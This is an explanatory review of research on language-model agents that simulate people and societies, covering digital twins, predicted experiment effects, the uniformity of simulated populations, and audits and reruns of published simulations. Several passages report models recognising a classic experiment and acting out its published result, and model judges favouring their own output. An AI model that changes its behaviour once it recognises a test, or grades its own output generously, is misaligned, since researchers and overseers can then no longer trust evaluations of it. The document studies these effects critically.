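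This failure is understandable, because none of the 200 transcripts stated how the person would play, and the model found some basis for inferring it in about one case in twenty. People can describe their values at length in an interview without revealing what they would do with a stranger's money. The failure matters more for simulated societies than the survey score does, because agents in a simulated economy spend their time making choices of this kind.

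### Predicting the result of an experiment

Many researchers want to know whether a message changes people's minds on average, not what a particular person will say. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In these experiments, randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. The team had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each group, and took the difference between the simulated groups as its prediction.

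These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), put the correlation at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear match. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. On a second set of 15 megastudies, which each test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

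However, simulated effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. Suppose three messages move real people by 1, 2 and 3 points and simulated people by 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but every simulated effect is three times too large. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the typical overestimate was about fivefold, even with agents built from interviews and survey answers.

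Such a simulation can help a campaign choose which of ten messages to test first, but it would be a bad guide to how many people the test needs. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to detect an effect of d standard deviations, so an effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group. If the simulation inflates that effect to 1.0, the researcher will recruit only 16 per group and probably fail to detect it.

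Correlations across only a few experiments are also fragile. The 2024 version of the 1,052-person study reported a correlation of 0.98 between the effects found in agents and those found in participants across its five experiments. The correlation fell to 0.68 after the researchers corrected the effect sizes for one experiment. With Claude Opus 5.5 it is 0.91, but that is still based on only five data points.

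### A model trained on choices

If language models are poor at predicting choices because they have mostly read text, then more data on choices should help. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model on written records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual tasks. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

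*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people reach their choices. Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that no human produced. Epstein makes the same point about the fern. A missing mechanism may not matter much to a social scientist who only wants predictions about situations similar to those already studied, but it matters a good deal in a simulated society, where the agents' own actions keep producing situations that nobody has studied.

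Some of what a model learns from past experiments carries over to new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, their best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of people's answers than those of the same model without the training.

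### Digital twins

A digital twin, a term common in market research, is an agent that stands for one particular person. The 1,052 agents were digital twins. The most thorough independent tests use a panel that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited for the purpose in *Twin-2K-500*. More than 2,000 people answered over 500 questions in four rounds. The data are public, so anybody can build twins from them.

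Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 new studies and compared the panel members' answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They registered the studies in advance so they could not pick out favourable results later. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20.

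A correlation of 0.20 is low. When two panel members differ on a question, comparing their twins' answers correctly identifies which member is higher about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Some of the shortfall is due to people's inconsistency, which limits every predictor, but most of it can't be. Even if people's answers correlated only 0.5 with their answers on another occasion, a perfect measure of their stable opinions could reach a correlation of about 0.7 with their answers.

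Such twins have correspondingly little practical value. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that replacing human subjects with simulated ones is unreliable, and mainly studies how to use a model's predictions alongside human data. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), a twin has to predict enough of the variation among people to justify its cost. The standard statistical method for combining twins' predictions with human data reduces the variance of an estimated average by at most the square of the correlation between twins' and people's answers. At a correlation of 0.20, the reduction is at most 4 percent, so 1,000 people with twins provide about as much information as 1,042 people without. At 0.7, they would provide about as much as 1,961.

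### Why these results don't contradict each other

Much of the apparent conflict between findings on simulated individuals comes from differences in how studies measure accuracy. The same technology appears to predict the results of experiments very well, survey answers fairly well, and differences between individual panel members poorly. In the invented example below, four people and their simulated twins answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7.

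| | Ann | Ben | Carla | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Twin | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The twins' answers have the same average and spread as the people's, because each row contains one 2, two 4s and one 6, but the correlation between people and their twins is zero. If a message then raises every person's and every twin's answer by one point, the simulated experiment will still give the correct effect. Errors about individuals cancel in an average as long as they aren't all in the same direction.

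A high rate of matching answers can also hide a failure to tell people apart. One survey question asked whether a police officer may strike a citizen who has used obscene language. The GPT-4o agents matched 94 percent of the participants, as good as the participants' own consistency, but the correlation between agents' and participants' answers was about zero. Evidently almost everyone gave the same answer, and the agents could not identify the few who didn't.

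Accuracy also depends on the kind of question. An interview about someone's life helps an agent predict their survey answers about their life and opinions, but helps little in predicting how they play a game. The person's other survey answers help even more than an interview when they cover the same subject. When Park and colleagues gave an agent these answers, it might have to predict the person's view of sex before marriage with their view of sex between teenagers available to read. The twins in the 19 studies had less closely related information, such as when they had to predict responses about hiring algorithms from answers to 500 general questions.

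Part of the disagreement remains even when the studies use the same measure. Peng and colleagues found that twins resemble a generic persona more than they resemble the person they simulate. Park and colleagues repeated this test with Claude Opus 5.5 and found the same problem in their demographic agents, which agreed with a generic simulation on 75 percent of the answers and with the actual person on 61 percent. Agents with both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64 percent and with the person on 73 percent. So a recent model with the right information can represent an individual on the General Social Survey, but nobody has shown that it can do so on subjects far from what the person has told it.

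*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a language model trained on survey results with a statistical model that uses only demographic characteristics. It measures error as the share of simulated answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the real one. On withheld questions from familiar kinds of survey, the language model's error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for the statistical model and 5.6 percent for giving every group the national figure. On new questions, the trained language model did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples (4.7 percent against 3.3), although the two were level on the familiar opinion surveys.

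If a question was already asked in an earlier survey, that survey's results may be the best source. The published results of the 2022 General Social Survey were closer to the overall distribution of the 1,052 participants' answers than any of the simulations were. The interviews add information about who gave which answer, which the survey results can't provide.

### Has the model read the study?

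Training text includes opinion polls, textbooks and psychology papers, so a model that appears to predict an experiment's result may be reproducing it from that text. Its accuracy may therefore not carry over to experiments nobody has run yet, where simulation would be most useful.

Memorisation can't explain all the results of the 1,052-person study, because the participants' individual answers were not public. It could more easily have influenced the results of the five experiments, which all repeat studies published between 2015 and 2017. One of those studies had reported that people are more willing to harm a stranger for gain if the description of the stranger is dehumanising. The 1,052 participants showed practically no such effect, but agents built from demographics or short self-descriptions did. These agents may have shown the effect because the model had learned the published finding,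 or because the hypothesis is plausible. The agents built from interviews agreed with the participants and showed no significant effect.

The best way to test whether a model is recalling specific results is to use studies that cannot have been in its training data. Many of the experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected had not been published or posted publicly when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results remained high for these studies, so recall is not the main reason for its success.

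Help from similar studies is harder to rule out. If an unpublished experiment tests whether a moral argument increases support for a climate policy, a model that has learned from the many published studies like it will make a good guess at the result. This is a legitimate way to predict, and human experts do the same. But it means the evidence covers new studies of familiar kinds. It is only weak evidence of how well models can simulate people in unprecedented situations, such as an economy where AI systems do most of the work. AI safety researchers most want to simulate situations of this kind.

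Much other research has not settled whether the models saw the test material in training. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* acknowledges that it could not determine whether the commercial models had seen the panel's classic psychological tasks in training, which only the companies that trained them could check. Similar doubts arise when an agent merely recognises that it is in an experiment.

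### The commercial stake

Businesses often survey potential customers before launching a product, and the start-up Simile offers digital twins that could answer instead. Simile raised 100 million dollars in February 2026 in a round led by Index Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) and the company's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026).

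Its founders are Park and two of his co-authors on the 1,052-person study, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang. Another co-author, Robb Willer, holds equity in the company and also co-wrote the study of 70 experiments. Park's ambitions go well beyond market research. In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he describes simulations that help to guide a society as one of two pillars of the advanced civilisations in science fiction, along with artificial general intelligence, and he sees an opportunity to make a first attempt at building one.

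Two of the most favourable studies in this field thus have authors who stand to gain if people trust simulated respondents, so tests by people without such a stake deserve extra weight. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the two studies. Park and colleagues disclose it, collected their data before the company existed and publish their code. Their revision also includes the correction from 0.98 to 0.68 and the failure in the economic games.

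### From individuals to a society

In all of these tests, each agent answered alone, and nothing it said changed what another agent saw. In a simulated society, agents mostly interact, so the results depend on how one agent responds to another's argument, invitation or insult, and how the other responds in turn, over hundreds of exchanges. An agent could reproduce someone's General Social Survey answers perfectly and still accept every invitation, as Smallville's agents tended to do.

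Small errors about individuals can also become large errors about groups. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. That number is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person with 0 starts, the person with 1 follows, then the person with 2, until all 100 have joined. Suppose a simulation has the correct number for 99 of them but gives a 2 to the person whose real number is 1. In the simulation, the first person riots alone. The simulation would score 99 percent on a test that checked each person separately, although it predicts one rioter instead of 100.

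## Why do simulated populations come out too uniform?

People who share an age, an income and a political party still disagree about many things, but simulated people with the same description tend to give the same answer. In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) prompted ChatGPT to take on a range of personas and rate 11 social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters, but individual ratings varied much less. The relationships between respondents' characteristics and their ratings also differed from those in the real data, and were sometimes reversed.

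Newer models have a similar problem in a less obvious form. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each with a persona based on one real participant's record in the European Social Survey, including their country and values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the real participants had also answered. The table sets the total variation in people's answers at 100. Its last two rows are rough calculations from the published figures.

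| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the persona explains | 19 | 62 | 47 |
| Remaining variation | 81 | 27 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 64 |

Most of the variation among real people comes from things the persona leaves out, such as an encounter with a police officer or an argumentative sister. The models reproduce only a fifth to a third of this variation. They also exaggerate the differences between personas, which offsets some of the loss. As a result, Gemini's total variation is almost the same as that of real people, and a check of the overall spread would miss the problem. The models' 15 answers also vary along fewer independent dimensions, about 5 by one measure, compared with 9.7 for people.

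Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies. The fourteen that compared agents with human data all looked at averages, but only nine also looked at variation. Seven of those nine found less variation among agents than among people. Wu and colleagues say that language models act as an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, for example, GPT-4 picked the numbers most popular with people (33, 50 and 66) but rarely any others.

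### How uniformity changes what a group does

A simulation can match a population's average and still get its behavior wrong. In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. With one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, all 100 end up rioting. If a simulation gives everyone the average threshold of 49.5, nobody starts, because each person is waiting for 50 others.

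A much smaller loss of variety has the same effect. GPT-5-mini's survey answers had 64 percent of the variance of human answers, or 80 percent of the standard deviation. Survey answers aren't riot thresholds, but if the spread of thresholds around their average also shrank to 80 percent, they would run from about 10 to about 89. No riot would start, because nobody would have a threshold of 0.

Uniformity can also make a group overreact. If each of 100 people would join a riot once 10 others were rioting, nine outside rioters would draw in nobody, but ten would draw in the whole crowd. A more varied crowd would usually respond more gradually.

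Some group outcomes can arise with little variety among agents. In Schelling's model, all the households followed the same rule and still became segregated. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that the amount of variation a simulation needs depends on the research question. A study of tipping points or the distribution of opinions needs a realistic amount, while a study of central tendencies may not. Nine of the studies they reviewed asked questions that need realistic variation, but only four of those checked both the average and the variation.

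Uniformity also makes a large simulation less informative than its size suggests. Suppose each agent's answer differs from the truth by some error, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r because part of each error comes from the model they share. For n agents:

```
                              variance of one error
variance of average error  =  --------------------- · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

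n

n
effective sample size      =  -------------------
                                1 + (n − 1) · r
```

If the errors were independent, r would be zero and only the first fraction in the top line would remain. The second formula gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally precise. For 10,000 agents with r = 0.1, it gives 10,000 / 1,000.9, or about 10. A million agents would also give about 10, because the result cannot exceed 1/r. Adding agents averages out the errors specific to each one but does not reduce the error they share.

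A researcher who ignores this will greatly overstate the precision of the results. If single answers are typically off by 20 points on a scale of 100, treating the 10,000 agents as independent gives a standard error of 0.2 points instead of the correct 6.3. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5 to simulate ratings from the American National Election Study and calculated confidence intervals as if real respondents had supplied them. The intervals contained the true average in only 3 percent of cases. They were too narrow because the simulated ratings varied too little, and they were centered on the wrong values because the model was biased.

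### One model behind every agent

In most simulations every agent runs on the same language model, so the agents differ only in their prompts. Their answers could still vary by chance, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "agree" had a probability of 70 percent and "disagree" 30 percent for some persona, repeated calls would split roughly 70 to 30, as a group of similar people might.

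Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that the probabilities are usually far more lopsided than this. They gave GPT-4o each of 100 combinations of a persona and a survey question 50 times. For 57 percent of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. They also asked the model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78 percent of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it returned 37 in about half the calls.

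Most programs have a setting called temperature, and raising it evens out the probabilities of the possible answers before one is drawn. But in some of these tests the leading answer was over a million times as probable as the next. A 70–30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17, and the company's software accepts at most 2. Suchecki and Florès likewise found that repeated runs of the same persona produced only about 12 percent as much variation as a persona leaves unexplained among people.

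### Training towards one best answer

A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Park and colleagues blamed this second phase for the agreeableness of Smallville's inhabitants. It also reduces variety, because a model rewarded for the best answer scores highest by giving that answer every time.

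Jang and colleagues tracked the effect through the training of OLMo 2, whose developers have released the model from every stage. They asked each version to produce answers in stated proportions and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match those proportions. The share was 24 percent for the base model, 32 percent after training on example answers, 41 percent after training on preferences between answers, and 44 percent after a last stage that rewarded verifiably correct solutions.

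More training doesn't always have this effect. The base version of Qwen2.5 had an error of 20 percent. A version with much more training on computer code had an error of 17 percent, while the assistant version had an error of 54 percent. These models are all small, because the developers of the largest models don't release their base versions.

Wu and colleagues attribute more of the uniformity to the original training, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. That explanation seems incomplete. A model trained to predict text gets its best score when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If 30 percent of writers disagree with something, a model that gives disagreement a 1 percent chance scores worse than one that gives it 30 percent. A model can still fail to learn rare views, because the text contains few examples of them. The base models that Jang and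 colleagues tested were also unreliable, and all of them failed when the task involved five possible answers in unequal proportions.

### Thin personas and descriptions from outside

A persona such as "a 45-year-old Polish woman with a degree" fits many people, so the model has to supply everything else about her. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that models fill these gaps with stereotypes.

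The European survey data fit this argument. Both models relied on a few items in the persona, usually those closest in meaning to the question. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70 percent of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third for people. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential item, the next one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. So if a persona says someone values tradition and the question is about religion, the agent will tend to give the traditional answer, even though many real people who value tradition would not.

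Stereotypes exaggerate the differences between groups as well as removing those within them. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three assistant models answer 59 questions about economics as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. The differences between the groups were about twice as large as in the real survey. A simulated debate between such Democrats and Republicans would start out too polarised. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and also found weak results for subgroups, even though sellers of simulated respondents often present subgroup results as a strength.

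Some of the stereotypes probably come from the people who wrote the training text. Writers seldom mention their own race or disability when discussing something else, so outsiders often write the text that names a group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested the consequences with 3,200 Americans and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check which set the answers from four 2023 language models resembled more.

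One question asked what it is like to have a particular identity in America. When the models answered as White people, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

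Outsiders often know a group by one or two traits, which presumably adds to the uniformity. The models' non-binary personas repeatedly described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while real non-binary participants described more complicated situations, such as using two sets of pronouns. All four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible positions.

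### How alike are different models?

Combining several models may add little variety to a simulation, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, collecting 50 answers per model to each request. They measured similarity with embeddings, the technique Smallville uses to find relevant memories. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

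*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and a tone. A metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief contain different ideas, but such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20 and 32 percent of them score above 0.8. In the original study, at least 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some convergence remains, though much less than the first comparison implied.

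Another objection is that nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. Their answers may also be similar, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

A later study sorted the models' metaphors for time by content instead of by embeddings and still found the answers strikingly alike. The river appeared in 80 percent of 750 answers from 15 newer models, and in 90 percent of answers from 43 of the original study's models. Time was one of the least varied topics when compared with 11 others, so these figures are probably near the upper end of the range across topics.

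### What the remedies achieve

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy but the least effective. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, high enough that it began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of four measures.

Varying the prompt works better. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, reworded the questions and moved the persona to a different place in the prompt. This reduced the difference between their simulated answers and real American survey results from 46 percent to 36 percent. It also brought the gap between Democrats and Republicans somewhat closer to the real one. But many simulations set out to study how agents change each other's opinions, and it is doubtful that an agent has an opinion to change if its answer depends on the order of the options.

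Longer personas help more when they come from the real person. In the 1,052-person study, agents with both an interview and survey answers resembled their own person more than a generic one. But each interview takes two hours, so a society of 10,000 agents would require 20,000 hours of interviews. Even rich data don't restore all the variety. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins varied less than the people they represented.

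Mixing models can raise the effective sample size, but only to the extent that the models make different errors. If 10,000 agents ran on four models with unrelated errors, and r was 0.1 within each model, they would be worth about 40 independent agents, instead of 10 with a single model. The prevalence of the river suggests that real models fall well short of this. Mixing also adds the wrong kind of variety, a division between models that no human society has. In the 595 runs by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, opinions drifted apart among Minitaur agents but not among Gemma agents.

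Training on human data has helped in some cases. It brought Kolluri and colleagues' model closer to the distribution of people's answers in new experiments, and agents trained on real social media posts avoided the near-total agreement seen among agents given only a short description. Li and Tao warn that models trained this way inherit the biases of their data and may fail in situations unlike those in the data. They don't measure this, but it is a serious concern for anyone who wants to simulate an economy that doesn't exist yet.

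Another option is to use base models, which have no assistant training to undo but don't follow instructions well. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore wrote the beginning of an interview and let the model continue it. The table gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, averaged over the whole population and the six groups. The last column shows the results when the researchers asked the assistant model to estimate the percentages directly instead of playing individual people.

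| Model | Base model plays people | Assistant plays people | Assistant estimates percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26.3% | 45.8% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 24.8% | 37.2% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 27.4% | 42.7% | 18.5% |

The base models were much better at playing people than the assistants, whose answers were 8 to 14 times as alike in wording. However, assuming that all four options were equally popular gave an error of 27.1 percent, and the base models hardly improved on that. They did better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. They also understated the differences between groups by about 30 percent, while the assistants doubled them.

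Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger assistant, estimated the percentages with an error of only 14.2 percent. A simulation can therefore ask the model for percentages and let ordinary code draw each agent's answer, much as AgentTorch does. This restores the spread of answers to a question with fixed options. It doesn't make the agents' conversations more varied, and if the program draws each answer separately, an agent may favour lower taxes when first asked and higher taxes when asked again.

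### When the agents represent AI systems

These remedies assume that the agents stand in for people. When a company offers an assistant to millions of customers, every copy may run on the same parameters, and a simulation of those assistants should be uniform too. The low effective sample size is then a real weakness of the population. If a firm has 100 copies of one model check a contract and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, it gets the equivalent of about nine independent opinions.

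The crowd with identical thresholds also becomes realistic. Suppose many investors leave their money to AI agents that run on one model, and each agent sells once prices have fallen by 5 percent. No agent would sell after a fall of 4 percent, but all of them would sell when it reached 5 percent. Giving the agents invented personalities in a simulation would hide this danger.

*Artificial Hivemind* lacks a human comparison, but that also matters less here. If most of the assistants in use compare time to a river, they are alike in that respect whether or not people would do the same.

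Researchers still have to show that the uniformity of their simulated AI systems matches that of real ones. Copies in actual use receive different instructions, tools and user histories. Reordering the options alone changed GPT-4o's answers, so copies given identical prompts in a laboratory probably agree more than copies in use. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers with a clear central idea, this cut the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A realistic simulation therefore needs data on which models are in use, in what proportions and with what instructions.

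A simulation that includes both people and AI systems needs the people to be varied and the AI systems to be uniform. If one model plays both, the simulated users will share the assistants' tastes and errors, and may find the assistants' arguments more convincing than real people would. Running the users on another company's model should reduce this overlap but probably won't eliminate it, because different companies' models are similar.

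## Do the group-level findings hold up when checked?

Even agents with realistic variety may not behave like people once they interact, so researchers also have to test what the group does. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that try to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen tested their results only by subjective judgement, such as whether the agents seemed believable or the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern. Twenty-two used such judgements as their main test. One person classified all the papers, so the counts are a little uncertain.

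### Why plausibility is weak evidence

The Smallville ratings showed that simulated behavior can be believable without being accurate. Untrained raters miss differences between simulated and real conversations that are clear in computer analysis. For example, the simulated ones are longer, more polite and more articulate.

Some studies save money by having a language model judge whether the agents' behaviour is plausible. Larooij and Törnberg call this circular. The judge and the agents are trained on much the same text, so the judge will miss errors they share. Models also tend to favour their own output. Supporters point out that model judges agree with human raters on some tasks, but Larooij and Törnberg take this agreement as a reason to doubt untrained human raters.

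Comparing the outcome with a well-known social pattern is an unreliable check because the agents may be repeating published research on that pattern, such as studies of echo chambers. Comparing it with an older simulation helps only if researchers have validated the older one.

Researchers can also compare a simulation with real data but measure the wrong thing. If they want to know how a recommendation algorithm changes what people share, showing that the agents' posts read like real posts is little evidence of this. They would need to compare what agents and people share after seeing the same material. Larooij and Törnberg found that even studies with objective measures rarely tested the mechanism they were supposed to explain.

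### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examines a much larger set, 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria. The percentages below come from the September 2026 version and exclude studies that reported too little detail to judge.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85.4% |
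| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents did, not to figures that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain something from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | A model can't tell from the instructions what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares the outcome with data on people | 36.1% |

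Only 14 studies met all six criteria, and 91.1 percent failed at least one. The rest lacked information on some criteria.

This doesn't mean that nine in ten results are wrong. Any single-round simulation fails the memory criterion, for instance, even if its question doesn't require memory. The criteria also don't apply to studies of how a group of AI systems behaves if nobody claims that the group mirrors a human one.

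Minimal control was the hardest criterion to judge. Assigning selfish personas is acceptable in a study of selfish people but not in a study of whether groups cooperate. Six language models classified each prompt as steering the agents or not, and a study failed if at least three classified its prompt as steering. Their verdicts varied widely, with GPT-5.6 passing 28 percent of the studies and Gemini 3.7 passing 73 percent. On 33 simulations, the models' verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the models often classified ordinary personality traits as steering. The audit's figure for minimal control is therefore a rough estimate, and it depends on the kind of model judge that Larooij and Törnberg distrust.

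### Agents that recognise the experiment

An agent that recognises a classic experiment may act out the published result. People can do the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which the expected effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

The researchers showed six recent models the instructions from the audited studies and asked what each experiment was about. The models were right in 65.2 percent of cases. They recognised about 95 percent of the bargaining games, in which players divide a sum of money, but only 8 percent of the crowd-movement simulations.

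An earlier pilot with older models had a recognition rate of 50.8 percent. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the rise to more capable models, which would mean progress in AI makes this problem worse. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of studies.

A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) asked twelve smaller models whether they recognised several classic games and found that their answers didn't predict how they played. In one of the PIMMUR reruns, however, agents cited the relevant theory in their reasoning before they acted. Recognition is a good reason to suspect a result, but researchers still have to test whether it changes when the agents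 can't recognise the experiment.

### Five simulations run again

The PIMMUR researchers repeated five published simulations with the violations removed. They chose papers that had released complete code, made claims about human behaviour, and broke the rule on control or on unawareness. The reruns can therefore show how a violation distorts a result, but not how many of the other studies would change.

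In the fake news simulation, two agents start with a false story, and agents then meet at random and decide whether to believe it. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that the agents should too. With this instruction, 56.1 percent of the agents believed the story. Without it, 32.8 percent did, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1). A repetition with reworded prompts gave a difference of 16.1 points (8.2 to 24.1).

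The printed statistics for this rerun are inconsistent. A t value of 4.35 with 17 degrees of freedom corresponds to a P value of about 0.0004, but the paper gives 0.011. The reworded version has a similar mismatch. The drop is probably still real, because both printed P values are below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the intervals roughly agree with the t values.

The corrected simulation is not necessarily closer to human behaviour. When the false story was about hurricanes at the equator, the agents rejected it by reasoning from elementary geography that many people would not know. In nearly every run, all the agents disbelieved the story within five rounds.

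**Social balance.** The psychologist Fritz Heider theorized that people avoid certain patterns of friendship, such as being friends with two people who are enemies. A later extension of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. In the original simulation, the prompt listed who was whose friend or enemy and asked each agent to update its relationships. The result was balanced in 60.7 percent of cases. When agents had to infer these relationships from a group discussion, the figure fell to 34.4 percent, a difference of 26.3 points (21.0 to 31.6). An agent with two friends who disliked each other usually commented on the tension and stayed friends with both.

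In separate tests of each change, interaction alone made almost no difference. Varied personas lowered the share of balanced results by 14 points (8.5 to 19.5), and concealing the theory lowered it by 26 points (20.9 to 31.9). Recognition of the theory therefore seems to have been the main cause of the balanced results.

Even the original figure may not have been evidence of balance. If each of the three pairs has one shared relationship, and a coin toss decides whether it is friendship or enmity, five of the eight possible outcomes count as balanced, or 62.5 percent. (If two agents can disagree about their relationship, the chance level is much lower.)

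In the telephone game, a message passes along a chain of 15 agents, each of which retells it in its own words. The original prompt asked the agents to be as accurate as possible. Without that request, the message lost its original meaning faster. The published coefficient is 0.011, and its z value implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.006 to 0.016. If the coefficient is the additional loss at each step, the additional loss over the whole chain is about 0.15, on a scale where identical messages score 1.

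*The PIMMUR Principles* lists the decay of messages among the effects that vanish or reverse in its reruns, but in this rerun the decay became stronger, and the agents' unusual accuracy disappeared instead. The paper also reports no significant difference between agents given no instructions and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two behave alike, because the estimated difference, 0.044, was four times as large as the one that was significant, and was only less precise.

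**The herd effect.** In the original experiment, a single agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had chosen each option. In the rerun, it learned the others' opinions from a round-table discussion instead. The odds of an agent changing its answer were 1.54 times as high in the original. For example, if 40 percent of agents changed their answers after a discussion, about 51 percent would do so after reading the totals. The paper gives no confidence interval, but its P value of less than 0.0001 implies one no wider than about 1.24 to 1.92.

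The herd effect is therefore weaker in the rerun, and it vanished in some configurations. But a discussion also conveys the majority's view less clearly than a list of totals does, and people too might conform less if they were unsure what the majority thought. The rerun can't distinguish this explanation from recognition of the experiment.

**Network growth.** New agents join a network one at a time and choose their friends. In many real networks, a few members have very many connections, and the number of connections per member roughly follows a power law. One explanation is that newcomers prefer people who are already popular. In the original simulation, each newcomer saw how many friends everyone had. The researchers had to shuffle the agents' names because the model tended to choose some names over others.

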